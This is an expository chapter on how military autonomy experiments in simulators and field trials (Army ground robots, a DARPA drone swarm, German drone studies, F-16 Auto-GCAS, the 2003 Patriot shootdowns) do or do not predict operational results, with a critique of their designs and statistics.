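The US Army Research Laboratory ran the same experiment in a simulator and then in the field, so the two can be compared. Bodt, Childers and colleagues (2010), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Two-Level Planning Technology Assessment*, tested three route-planning programs for the Experimental Unmanned Vehicle, a four-wheeled robot weighing 3,500 pounds. On each route they blocked the planned path, so the robot had to find its own way out of a dead end. The simulator connected to the robot's software in the same way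 as the real vehicle's hardware, and the field runs took place at Fort Indiantown Gap in Pennsylvania in April 2009. No operator could step in to help, so the results cover only the robot's performance.

| Planner | Reached the goal in the simulator | Reached the goal in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to nearby obstacles | 14% | 33% |
| Weighs nearby obstacles against the whole route | 43% | 48% |
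| Redraws the whole route as it learns | 100% | 64% |

The simulator ranked the planners correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. By the researchers' count, it predicted about 48% of the field results. Some of the misses came from small details. On one route, the simulated bushes left the robot room to turn round, but the real trail usually forced it to reverse, and on one run it backed into a rock.

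The simulator also gave the same outcome every time the researchers repeated a run, so its 63 runs carried no more information about success than 21 would have. Using them to estimate variation for a sample-size calculation would have given zero. Bodt and colleagues still thought the simulator invaluable for planning. Before they had it, they struggled to choose routes of the right difficulty and wasted test time as a result.

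### Mixing real and simulated vehicles

Live-virtual trials usually combine real and simulated vehicles, but they can combine other real and simulated elements too. Erwin's *Who's driving?* describes a six-week Army experiment at Fort Knox in which soldiers rode in the back of a real armoured vehicle that drove itself. They could see outside only through cameras. While they planned a route, simulated enemy soldiers appeared as icons on their screens, and the researchers deliberately gave them more than they could handle.

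Simulated vehicles tend to cause fewer problems than real ones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes an exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021. A single commander usually directed a mix of real and simulated drones and ground robots. The simulated ones carried out their orders automatically and could not block one another. The real ones got in each other's way after take-off, and the drones needed new batteries every 10 to 20 minutes. Adding 30 simulated vehicles therefore probably gives a commander less work than adding 30 real ones. A team can reduce this difference by giving the simulated vehicles the failure rates it has measured on the real ones.

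Mixing real and simulated drones can also bias a comparison. If one condition uses a real drone and the other adds a simulated one, the measured effect of the second drone includes the effect of its being simulated. The team can avoid most of this bias by using the real drone in half of the one-drone runs and the simulated one in the other half, so that both conditions have the same share of real flying.

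A more serious problem is that an order meant for a simulated vehicle can launch a real one. At Fort Campbell, the software that chose vehicles for each task would pick real and simulated ones alike. One commander had to select only simulated drones from the launch area by hand, knowing that "a mistake there would be potentially dangerous to the safety spotter crew". The display marked the simulated vehicles, but avoiding a mistake still depended on the commander's attention. A software lock that stops real vehicles from accepting orders would be safer. It would also give cleaner workload data, since both commanders found this selection stressful and no commander in a war would have to do it.

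### The Army's vehicle trials

The Experimental Unmanned Vehicle had gone through a much larger set of live trials in 2002 and 2003. Schipani's *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations* reports 646 runs across three test areas, a desert in Utah and a wooded area and a small town at Fort Indiantown Gap. The robot followed a planned route by itself while the operator watched from another vehicle. A third vehicle drove between them, and its crew could stop the robot in an emergency. If the robot got stuck, for instance after backing up three times without finding a way forward, it could signal the operator, who could then drive it with a joystick.

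The experimenters varied terrain difficulty, the length or type of the mission, the robot's top speed, and whether the driver of the operator's vehicle could see the robot. Two civilian technicians did all 646 runs. One had about a year's experience driving ground robots remotely, and the other had three weeks' experience. Six soldiers took part only in side experiments, whose results Schipani leaves out.

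| Test area | Missions completed | Interventions on the easier course | Interventions on the harder course | Workload without intervention (0 to 10) | Workload during intervention (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 171 of 177 | 3 | 45 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Woods | 155 of 181 | 110 | 67 | 2.4 | 7.75 |
| Town | 264 of 288 | 48 | 58 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

The robot operated without help about 94.5% of the time. When it needed help, the operator's workload rose to roughly three or four times its usual level. The increase appeared in all three areas and is almost certainly real, but the scoring probably exaggerates its size. If an operator driving by joystick did not answer a request for a rating, the experimenters assumed that he was overloaded and recorded the maximum rating. This is a sensible guess, but it means that part of the recorded increase was assumed rather than measured.

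In the woods, the course that experts had rated easier needed far more interventions than the one they had rated harder. Rain had soaked the ground, and unexpected snow made the vehicle slip. Schipani takes this as an argument for testing outdoors, and the argument is sound, because a simulator built from the original map would not have reproduced the added difficulty. The effect of the weather also means that the terrain comparison in the woods applies only to those two courses on the days the team used them.

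The 646 runs are good evidence about how often this robot got stuck on these courses, but much weaker evidence about operators, because the statistical tests treat runs by only two people as independent (pseudoreplication). Schipani reports a power of 0.053 for detecting a difference between the two operators, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, so the test had almost no chance of finding a real difference.

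The trials did not vary the level of autonomy either, so they cannot show whether another level would have been better. Schipani calls the level "management by consent", although the robot drove without waiting for approval and needed the operator only when it was stuck. The operators had no other task, and their low workload between interventions suggests that they could have taken on more, perhaps a second robot.

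Hill and Bodt (2007), in *A field experiment of autonomous mobility*, tried that with two soldiers. Each looked after one or two of the robots, downloaded and reported on simulated reconnaissance images, and responded to unexpected help requests from the robots. This was closer to a scout's real job than watching one robot drive. Their observations were based on workload ratings, the experimenters' notes and informal interviews.

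A trial with only two people can reveal a confusing screen or what a soldier does when both robots need help at once, but it cannot measure how much work the second robot adds for soldiers in general.

### Rules for running live trials

Something goes wrong on most days of a live trial, and the team may have only minutes to decide whether to stop, carry on or repeat the run. The team should write rules for these decisions in advance, because tired people who want a good result tend to be lenient with the condition they favour. For the road search, the rules might look like this.

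| Event | What the team does | How the run counts |
|---|---|---|
| The drone comes within 30 metres of a person or a power line | The safety pilot takes over and ends the run | A failed run, with the cause |
| The safety pilot corrects the drone and hands it back | The run continues | A completed run with one safety intervention |
| The radio link fails for over a minute | The drone flies home | An incomplete run, which stays in the results even if the team repeats it |
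| The data recorder stops | The team ends the run and repeats it | Void, with the reason in the log |
| The wind is over the drone's limit before take-off | The team waits or moves to another day | Postponed |
| The operator misses every truck | The run continues | A valid result |

#### Ending and replacing runs

Abort criteria should be the same in every condition and based on things people can count or measure. In the 2009 experiment, Bodt and colleagues ended a run if the robot backed up too many times, circled repeatedly in the dead end or needed an emergency stop. They also recorded separately whether the robot escaped from the dead end and whether it reached the goal. Six field runs got past the blockage and then failed for another reason. The best planner solved 79% of the blockages but reached the goal on only 64% of its runs, a difference that a single score would not have shown.

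Replacing failed runs can bias the comparison, because the condition may have caused the failure. Under a veto rule, for example, a drone might circle more often and lose its radio link when it flies low behind trees. Suppose each rule gets 40 runs, and the link fails on eight runs with veto and two with approval. On completed runs, operators find 90% of trucks with veto and 85% with approval, but under either rule they find only 40% when the link fails. If the team replaces every failed run, veto appears to be 5 points better. If it keeps them, veto averages 80% and approval about 83%.

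A safe rule is to replace a run only for faults that could not depend on the condition, such as a flat battery in the data recorder. Somebody who has not seen the operator's score should decide. The replacement run should use the same operator and condition, at the next free slot. The report should state how many runs the team replaced under each rule.

#### Safety interventions

Safety staff prevent some of the failures that a trial is meant to find. If a safety pilot takes over a drone that would have hit a wire, the run looks normal unless someone logs the intervention. Each log entry should give the time, the vehicle, the condition, who acted and what would probably have happened otherwise. The safety pilot will often know which rule is in use and may intervene sooner if he distrusts it, so the team should set a distance or speed at which he takes over. He must still be free to act earlier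 if he thinks someone is in danger, and should then record that the threshold had not been reached.

Live trials also need rules for when the operator may help the robot. In the vehicle trials, operators could take control only in about 15 situations that the experimenters had defined. Without such a list, a nervous operator would have intervened more often than a calm one, and the robot would have looked less capable as a result. The log must also show who gave each order. On one shift at Fort Campbell, two commanders directed the swarm together, and the computer did not record which of them issued each task, so Adams and colleagues could not match workload to orders.

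#### Weather and lost days

Weather records should cover each run. Adams and colleagues give one line of weather per day, with gusts of up to 29 miles an hour on 12 November and 32 on 18 November. But they describe gusts of 28 miles an hour on 17 November as the strongest the team met during a shift, so the strongest gusts on the other two days must have come outside shifts. It takes a minute to write down the wind, rain, temperature and light at the start and end of each run. A photograph of the ground would also help, since soaked soil can affect a run long after the rain has stopped.

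The design can also limit how much differences between times of day and between days distort the results. Bodt and Brodeen's *Study Design to Assess the Autonomous Mobility of the Experimental Unmanned Vehicle* sets out a draft plan for the vehicle trials, with 144 missions in six days at a site. The two teams swapped courses at midday, so both courses got morning and afternoon runs every day. Each team needed two days to complete all 12 combinations of distance, speed and line of sight on a course. The draft suggests arranging the combinations so that a difference between the two days could be confused only with the interaction between speed and line of sight.

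On one day the robot would be in view for the fast runs and out of view for the slow runs, and the next day would reverse this. If it snowed on the second day, half of that day's runs would still be fast and half would have the robot in view, so the snow would affect both speeds and both kinds of view equally. It would spoil the estimate of the interaction between speed and view, but the team cared less about that.

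Bodt and Brodeen also left the tenth and last day free to make up lost runs. They planned for soldiers to spend the first day driving ordinary crewed vehicles round the same courses, as a baseline for the robot. They acknowledged that holding the crewed and robotic runs on different days was a weakness. Mixing a few crewed runs into each day would have fixed this but replaced some robot runs.

Testing in several places also varies the weather and terrain, which protects against drawing conclusions from a single week of rain. According to Cubber et al., the European project iMUGS held at least six large field campaigns across Europe, in which soldiers and ground robots divided up mission goals through planning software.

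#### Keeping the system the same

Developers want to fix faults as soon as they find them, but a trial that compares levels of autonomy has to freeze the software before the first scored run. At Fort Campbell, the team added tools during the exercise that made it easier to give orders, and one commander thought they had lowered his workload in the later shifts. By then he had also had more practice and the most important visitors had gone home, so nobody can tell how much each of the three contributed. If a dangerous fault forces a change, the team should treat the runs before and after the change as separate blocks and test every condition in both.

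### Three ways to drive a robot at Fort Bliss

In September 2008, the Army compared levels of autonomy in a live trial at Fort Bliss, Texas. *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, by Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, describes how 13 soldiers controlled the Experimental Unmanned Vehicle from a moving armoured vehicle. The soldiers first trained in a copy of the control station, with a simulated robot on a computer model of the same desert. A safety driver and two experimenters then rode with each soldier on the real course, about 3.3 kilometres long.

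The three conditions differed in who steered. Under remote driving, the soldier drove throughout. Under takeover, the robot drove itself, and the soldier switched to remote driving when it needed help. Under the steerable waypoint, the robot's self-driving stayed on, and the soldier moved a target point in front of the robot, which chose its own path to the point. Each soldier drove two missions in each condition. The course had barrels, which the robot could detect, and traffic cones, which were too low for its sensors.

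| | Remote driving | Takeover | Steerable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the mission | 16.7 minutes | 23.8 minutes | 24.5 minutes |
| Time per obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Standing still at each obstacle | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Distance from the ideal path at obstacles | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |

Remote driving was fastest by a wide margin. Self-driving reduced the soldiers' driving to just over half of the mission, but they did not report a lower workload. In the waypoint condition, they were more frustrated and rated their own performance lower than in the other two conditions. The soldiers answered about a dozen radio questions per mission that tested their situation awareness. On questions about what would happen next, they were slowest in the waypoint condition. Differences in accuracy were not significant.

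Thirteen people who each tried every condition are enough to establish a seven-minute gap in mission time. But several choices in the trial favoured remote driving. The ideal path came from an expert who drove the course remotely, so a robot that took a different safe route scored worse. The cones forced soldiers to step in at places the robot could not handle. Most of the radio questions were about the robot, and someone already steering it will find those easier to answer.

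The task also gave the soldiers little else to do with the time that self-driving freed. They said they could not drive remotely and do their other mission tasks at the same time, and all 13 said they would use the self-driving system in the field. The ranking might have been different if they had also had to search for roadside bombs.

Alban and colleagues attribute much of the poor result to training, which lasted half a day. All 13 soldiers were tank drivers, whose job is to keep direct control of the vehicle. The training explanation is plausible and fits the soldiers' complaint that the robot did not respond when they moved the waypoint. But every soldier had the same training, so the trial cannot show whether more would have helped. The change in performance between the first and second missions would have been a partial check, but the researchers do not report it. The trial supports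 only the narrow conclusion that tank drivers with half a day's training on an early version of the waypoint did better without it.

### The swarm at Fort Campbell

The Fort Campbell exercise was far larger, with 81 to 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones on the main test days. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset inside a building, out of sight of the vehicles, and gave them tasks such as searching the outside of a house. The vehicles planned their own routes, and software could choose which of them to send. Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017.

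Adams and colleagues recorded data on 12 of the team's 20 shifts. A program estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from body sensors, a microphone and a noise meter, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were overload. The paper gives 3.2%, which results from dividing by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.

The average doesn't show that overload was more frequent in front of an audience. On 16 November, invited visitors watched the first 35 minutes, when 70 of that day's 127 overload readings occurred. Overload made up 16% of the readings while they watched and about 5% afterwards. The audience added to the commander's stress, which the commander had rated at the maximum a quarter of an hour before the start. It also changed how the commander worked. Commanders normally wait for vehicles that are blocking each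 other to clear on their own, but with visitors watching, this one stepped in early to get the swarm moving.

Rain on 11 November moved five shifts into a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only simulated vehicles. Adams and colleagues have data for four of them. One, with only 26 vehicles, had the highest rate of overload in the exercise, at 72 of 761 readings (9.5%). Another shift with 26 vehicles had no overload, and one with 80 vehicles had 5 overload readings out of 574. The hotel shifts produced slightly more overload than the live ones, 3.9% against 2.9%. Either simulated vehicles in a warm room can be as demanding as real ones in the cold, or the estimates depend on something other than the number and kind of vehicles.

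The workload estimates are open to doubt. The noise meter failed on every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Those values went into the estimates of both mental and auditory workload. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers used a fixed average from an earlier model instead of measuring visual workload. One commander thought vision was the largest part of the job. A fixed value cannot rise when the display becomes crowded, so it probably hid some overload.

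The program had also learned to estimate workload from a different task, in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. Adams and colleagues found that it counted stress as physical effort, and that its estimates were often well above the commanders' own ratings. They argue that the estimates still rose when the commanders were busier. This was true in many cases, but it supports comparing readings within a shift better than it supports judging whether any one reading was above or below the overload threshold.

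The number of estimates adds less evidence than it seems to, because each one uses the previous 30 seconds of data, so neighbouring estimates overlap heavily, and all of them come from two people. Neither commander worked entirely alone. Other team members changed batteries, watched for danger and ran the software that passed on orders, and one of them often told the commander which tasks to give.

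The exercise showed that one of the system's developers, with this support, can direct a swarm of around 100 vehicles, some of them simulated, for hours at a time in a built-up area. It gives no evidence on which level of autonomy is best, because the team did not set and compare different levels.

Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles by hand was among the most demanding parts of the job, and one felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose. To compare the two methods, a team could randomly assign hand selection to some shifts and software selection to others, with the same missions and number of vehicles. It should also plan for the radio network to fail, because the longest spell of overload, just over four minutes on 17 November, came while the network was down and the commander was trying to give orders that did not go through.

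## Whether laboratory findings hold in operations

A simulator trial shows which autonomy rule worked best for a particular group of operators on a particular set of simulated roads. A military force wants to know whether that rule will also work best for other operators, on real roads, against an enemy. How well the trial predicts this depends on several kinds of validity.

### Kinds of validity

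Internal validity is the degree to which the factor the experimenter varied, and nothing else, caused the difference in results. In the Fort Bliss trial, every soldier drove the robot in all three conditions, so differences between soldiers cannot explain why remote driving was fastest.

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, equipment and settings. The Fort Bliss trial is weaker on this measure because its result may hold only for newly trained tank drivers. Internal and external validity often conflict. For example, holding a truck detector at exactly 90% correct makes it easier to see what caused a result, but no fielded detector is that steady.

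A simulator has relative validity if it puts the options in the same order as real-world results do, and absolute validity if its measurements also match. The Army's simulator test of three route planners had relative validity, because the field runs put them in the same order, but it lacked absolute validity, because it exaggerated the differences between them.

A commander needs only the ranking of the planners to choose one, but needs actual numbers to decide how many spare robots to send or to know how many drones an operator can supervise.

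### Better while it works, worse when it fails

The most relevant laboratory finding is that more automation helps while the machine works but does more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine works at a higher level within one of the four stages of a task or takes over a later stage.

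Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them published with a fourth researcher. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, treating differences that were not significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every step up in automation improves the score, −1 if every step lowers it, and 0 if there is no pattern.

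| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The routine benefit is well supported. The other results are less certain because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. With the usual two-sided tests, only the routine benefit would be significant at 5%.

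The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments in which the automation began to choose the action as well as analyse information, with averages of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. On the road search, this is the step from marking a probable truck to deciding to circle it, so the finding bears directly on the choice between rules. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin group ran both. That is enough evidence to justify testing a breakdown under each rule, but not to predict what will happen.

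The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about military operators. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Neither of the two experiments on drone supervision found a benefit to routine performance, which got worse as automation increased in one and did not change in the other. Because the method reduces each result to a rank, it can show the direction of an effect but not its size, so the meta-analysis has relative validity at best.

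### A test with professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Crews worked through procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Crews with more support did no worse when something failed, and their situation awareness scores were higher. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off is of little use to designers of complex systems.

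Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the trade-off. Their best point is that the fault was a valve that would not close, while the support software kept working. Such software ought to help a crew deal with a stuck valve. On the road search, the equivalent would be to test how operators cope with a flat drone battery and conclude that they would also cope if the truck detector stopped working.

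The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the values. With eight crews, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation. The operators' own ratings also fitted the trade-off, since they felt more out of touch with the process when the computer did more.

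Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they say that whether it applies to such settings is an open question. That seems right, because the results from professional operators neither confirmed nor refuted the laboratory finding.

### German drones in a simulator and in the air

An experiment that ran the same conditions in a simulator and in flight would measure transfer directly. Two experiments at the Bundeswehr University Munich resemble this design. *Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung* (Rudnick, 2024), a dissertation on variable levels of automation, describes software that let an operator give a drone a whole task (such as scouting a route), change parts of the plan it had made, or move waypoints and point the camera by hand.

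In the first experiment, four crews each flew five missions in a helicopter simulator. The participants were experienced helicopter pilots, most of whom had left active service. In each crew, one pilot flew the helicopter while the other commanded the mission and supervised three simulated drones, which scouted the route and the landing zone ahead.

The four commanders differed widely in how often they took manual control. The third did so two to three times as often as either of the first two, and the fourth three to four times as often. About three-quarters of the interventions were to the camera. Every crew reached its objectives, and on average the helicopter spent 90% of its flight over ground the drones had already scouted. Four commanders are too few to show whether taking manual control more often worked better, which the force would need to know before deciding what to teach.

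The experiment also let every commander use every kind of control throughout, so the results cannot show how the missions would have gone without manual control. Any test of this kind has the further problem that manual control is most useful when something happens that the designers did not foresee, and an experimenter cannot schedule such an event. Rudnick therefore left some known gaps in the software. In every mission, for example, a radio message told the crew to keep the drones to one side of a building where other troops were operating. The software did not have this information, so the commander had to redraw the route. This is a sensible solution, but by the fifth mission a commander was probably expecting the message.

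Some of the numbers could not have transferred to a real mission. The simulation counted an object as detected as soon as it entered the camera's view, so the detector never missed an object in view or mistook a trailer for a truck. The radio link to the drones also never failed.

Rudnick's estimate that an operator with no other duties could run ten drones is too high even for the simulator. Eye-tracking data suggested that the commander spent about 10 minutes per mission on each drone, which worked on its tasks for about 26 minutes. By the usual formula, one operator could keep at most (10 + 26)/10, or about 3.6, drones busy. Rudnick multiplies this by the three drones in the experiment, although 3.6 is already the total. Ten drones would need about 100 minutes of attention in a mission that lasted about 47.

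The second experiment used one real drone, which a single operator controlled from a van fitted out as a ground station. It compared three kinds of access to the low-level functions:

- With task-based control, the operator could only give the drone whole tasks.
- With free access, the operator could use every function at any time.
- With guided access, the operator first had to give the drone a task and could then change parts of the resulting plan, so the software knew what the operator was trying to do and could warn of conflicts.

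In *Experimental Evaluation of a Scalable Autonomy Concept for Cognitive Agents*, Rudnick and Schulte (2017) report that the two configurations with low-level access significantly improved mission performance and that rated workload fell slightly. Rudnick credits guided access with more flexible control and fewer errors.

The choice of missions explains much of the improvement. Rudnick expected no difference on standard missions, so he picked four that the automation was not designed for. In one, the drone had to find a position from which its camera could see into a cave. In another, the software still treated a destroyed air-defence site as active and planned around it. If the experimenter picks tasks that the software gets wrong, operators who can correct it will almost always do better than those who cannot. The result shows that operators can use these controls with a real aircraft,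 but not how much they would gain from them in an ordinary month of missions.

| | Helicopter simulator | Flight trial |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's place | Cockpit, while commanding a helicopter | Ground station, with a secondary reporting task |
| Drones | Three, simulated | One, real |
| Planned mission length | 35 to 60 minutes | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Access to low-level functions | Every kind, for everyone | Three kinds, compared |

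The two experiments used much of the same software but had no comparison in common, so they do not measure whether findings transfer from the simulator to flight. If operators performed differently in the air than in the helicopter simulator, any of the differences in the table could be the reason. Rudnick and Schulte's summary mentions both simulated and real flights with the small drone, but it gives one result for both. Separate results for the simulated and real flights, covering the same three kinds of access and the same missions, would show whether the simulator had exaggerated the benefit of low-level control, without requiring new flights.

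### Automatic rescue in the F-16

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) across its F-16 fleet in 2013. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls it upright and pulls up without first getting the pilot's approval. On the ten-level scale, this is a high degree of automation for a life-or-death decision, and the trade-off would lead a designer to expect problems.

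ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of US Air Force slides posted by an Australian air-safety society, traces the collision avoidance system's development back to 1983 or earlier and describes fierce resistance from pilots. Test pilots had strong views on how often the system could act unnecessarily, a limit called the "nuisance budget", which *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) covers. Pilots will soon switch off a rescue system that interrupts a low-level attack for no reason.

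Once the system was in service, Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied what led operational fighter pilots to trust it (*Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, 2016). *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of a longer study based on interviews with F-16 pilots. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but remained somewhat sceptical of it. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 saved, over Syria. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes an allied pilot who lost consciousness on a training flight and survived because the system recovered the aircraft. The system had saved four pilots by then.

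No laboratory experiment could have produced this evidence, since a volunteer at a desk will not see a system save a friend and come to trust it for that reason. But the evidence comes from interviews, and there was no comparison group of similar pilots without the system.

The F-16 case suggests a limit to the trade-off. The experiments behind the meta-analysis mostly gave the machine part of the operator's regular work, so the operator had less practice and paid less attention. Auto-GCAS leaves the pilot to fly and acts for a few seconds in an emergency. If it fails, he is usually no worse off than he would be without it. The exception would be a pilot who flies lower because he relies on the system. Ho and colleagues found that a display cue warning that the system is about to act might change how pilots fly. A designer who wants the benefits of a high level of autonomy without the loss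 of skill could look first at functions that are needed only in an emergency.

Trust also changes over a much longer period than most trials cover. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed over 200 hours of test flights of an optionally piloted aircraft between 2021 and 2023 to trace how trust grew or declined.

Operators can also rely on automation too little. The Air Force slides discuss Auto-GCAS alongside the crash of an Army Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen, and the briefer asks why crews are reluctant to use the automation they have. Experiments that only test what happens when automation fails will miss accidents of this kind.

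### The Patriot shootdowns

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns are the military case that best fits the trade-off. Patriot is a US air-defence missile system that can identify and engage targets largely by itself. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

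The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early tests, studied the shootdowns for the Army. He blamed both the design and the training. The designers had automated one control function after another without asking what job this would leave the operators, who ended up supervising a process they rarely touched. The Army trained them through routine drills and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, so few crews knew enough to judge when the software was wrong. Hawley also doubted that orders to be more vigilant would help, because people cannot stay alert through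 days when nothing happens and then make a good decision within a minute.

This account is persuasive, but two accidents cannot show that a lower level of autonomy would have been better, because there was no manually operated Patriot force to compare with the automatic one. A slower, more sceptical crew might have spared the Tornado but let a real missile through. Other things also went wrong, including problems with the equipment and codes that identify friendly aircraft. The evidence for Hawley's point about training is stronger, because it explains why the operators' formal right to stop an engagement did so little. They had neither the time nor the knowledge to use it.

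Few laboratory experiments could show the effect of years of drills in trusting a system, because a student who has had 30 minutes of instruction has not had those drills.

### Rare targets

Experimenters include plenty of targets because they need data. Targets are usually scarce in operations, so a larger share of alerts will be false even if the software is as good as it was in the laboratory.

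Suppose the truck detector marks 95% of trucks and also marks 5% of the other shapes, such as trailers and rocks. In the laboratory, half of the shapes are trucks. Out of 10,000 shapes, the software marks 4,750 of the 5,000 trucks and 250 of the 5,000 others, so 95% of its alerts are right. On a real road, perhaps 1% of the shapes are trucks. Out of 10,000 shapes there, the software marks 95 of the 100 trucks and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of its 590 alerts, or 16%, are right.

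| Trucks in 10,000 shapes | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Key presses under approval | Key presses under veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 4,750 | 250 |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 95 | 495 |
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% | about 10 | about 500 |

The last two columns assume an operator who always judges correctly. He presses a key to accept each correct alert under the approval rule, or to cancel each false alert under the veto rule. In the laboratory, the veto rule saves him nearly all of the work. On the real road, it gives him five times as much work as the approval rule, and every false alert he fails to cancel sends the drone to circle a rock. The approval rule is therefore better on the road, even though the software and operator are the same, so the rarity of real targets can destroy relative validity as well as absolute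 validity.

The proportion of trucks also changes what operators learn. When half the shapes are trucks, accepting every alert is right 95% of the time, and operators quickly learn to do it. When only 1% are trucks, accepting every alert is wrong five times in six, and most people would start to ignore the alerts, including the correct ones. Unmarked shapes, however, become much safer to dismiss, because only about one in 2,000 is a truck, compared with one in 20 in the laboratory.

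Patriot probably shot down friendly aircraft too rarely for peacetime trials to reveal the risk. The Defense Science Board's 2005 review compared about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties with nine engagements of enemy missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. By the rule of three, a test would need about 60,000 friendly passes without an error to rule out a rate that high, which is far more than any test programme flies. Many of the sorties never came near a Patriot, so the true rate per pass was higher, but probably still far too low for trials to detect.

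### Other things that change in the field

Software also fails less often in operations. Laboratory software is often wrong 10% or 40% of the time, so participants soon learn to check it. An operator whose software fails once a month learns to stop checking, and when it does fail, he may never have seen it happen before. Laboratory experiments therefore probably understate the harm that a rare failure does, although no experiment in the meta-analysis ran long enough to show this.

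A long watch makes this worse. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer like a clock hand for hours and report its occasional double jumps, a task modeled on the work of radar operators. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. In most of the trials described so far, simulator runs lasted 5 to 20 minutes, so the operators were still fresh at the end. If the veto rule leaves an operator with almost nothing to do, its disadvantage may appear only in the second hour.

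Real danger changes people's decisions as well as their performance. In the German simulator, three of the four commanders made a total of ten decisions to leave a drone within range of enemy weapons because its task mattered more. The fourth crew refused longer exposure, saying it wanted to protect the equipment. The first three might have been more careful with real drones, since losing a simulated one has no consequences. Rudnick warns that crews may behave differently with simulated aircraft. Danger can also make crews less cautious about firing. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has a strong reason to fire early, which a participant in an experiment lacks. The overload readings from the swarm exercise suggest that even an audience can have some of the same effects as danger.

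An enemy who adapts is the hardest of these to reproduce. In the German simulator, the software placed enemy units along the route the commander had planned, which was a fair way to give every crew a similar task. But a real enemy would respond to the drones, for example with decoys. Decoys hurt the veto rule more than the approval rule, because under the veto rule a drone circles each decoy unless the operator stops it in time. If a trial without decoys ranked the two rules, the ranking might hold only until the enemy learned which rule was in use.

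### How much to trust a laboratory ranking

There is still a good case for using laboratory results to choose between options. Gregory Mitchell made the broadest comparison in 2012, when he matched 217 laboratory effects in psychology with field effects on the same topics, taken from 82 meta-analyses. The correlation was about 0.64, and only about one effect in seven changed direction in the field. Large laboratory effects held up better than small ones. The correlation was about 0.89 in the psychology of work and organisations, the area closest to experiments with military operators, and about 0.53 in social psychology.

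If autonomy experiments follow the pattern in Mitchell's sample, a force that relies on the laboratory ranking will choose the better option most of the time, and more often when the gap is large. The Army's three planners fit this pattern, since their order stayed the same but the sizes of the differences changed. A 20-point advantage in a simulator would then be worth acting on, but a 3-point advantage might well reverse.

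Mitchell's comparison, however, could include only topics studied often enough in the field, and most of those concern ordinary behaviour in ordinary conditions. There are too few field studies of how crews respond when their software fails in war. His figures therefore support trusting laboratory findings on routine performance, where the evidence for the benefit of automation was already strongest, more than findings on failures.

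Others think that only tests under operational conditions count. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and that the behaviour of complex systems is essentially unpredictable. On this view, combining the results of simple experiments will never show how a Patriot battery behaves, so researchers should study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. The rarity example gives this argument some support, because a reader who knew only the laboratory results would have chosen the wrong rule.

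But anyone who knew how many trucks to expect could have calculated the reversal before the first drone flew. Much of what looks unpredictable about a fielded system comes from conditions that the experiment left out, and some of these, such as the share of targets and the length of the watch, are easy to include.

Operational tests use real crews and real terrain, but they also miss a good deal because they take place in peacetime, with few runs and no enemy trying to kill the crew. Patriot had been through years of testing and a previous war before 2003. Evidence from operations, like that on the F-16, usually lacks a comparison, so it can show that a system works but seldom that another level of autonomy would have worked less well.

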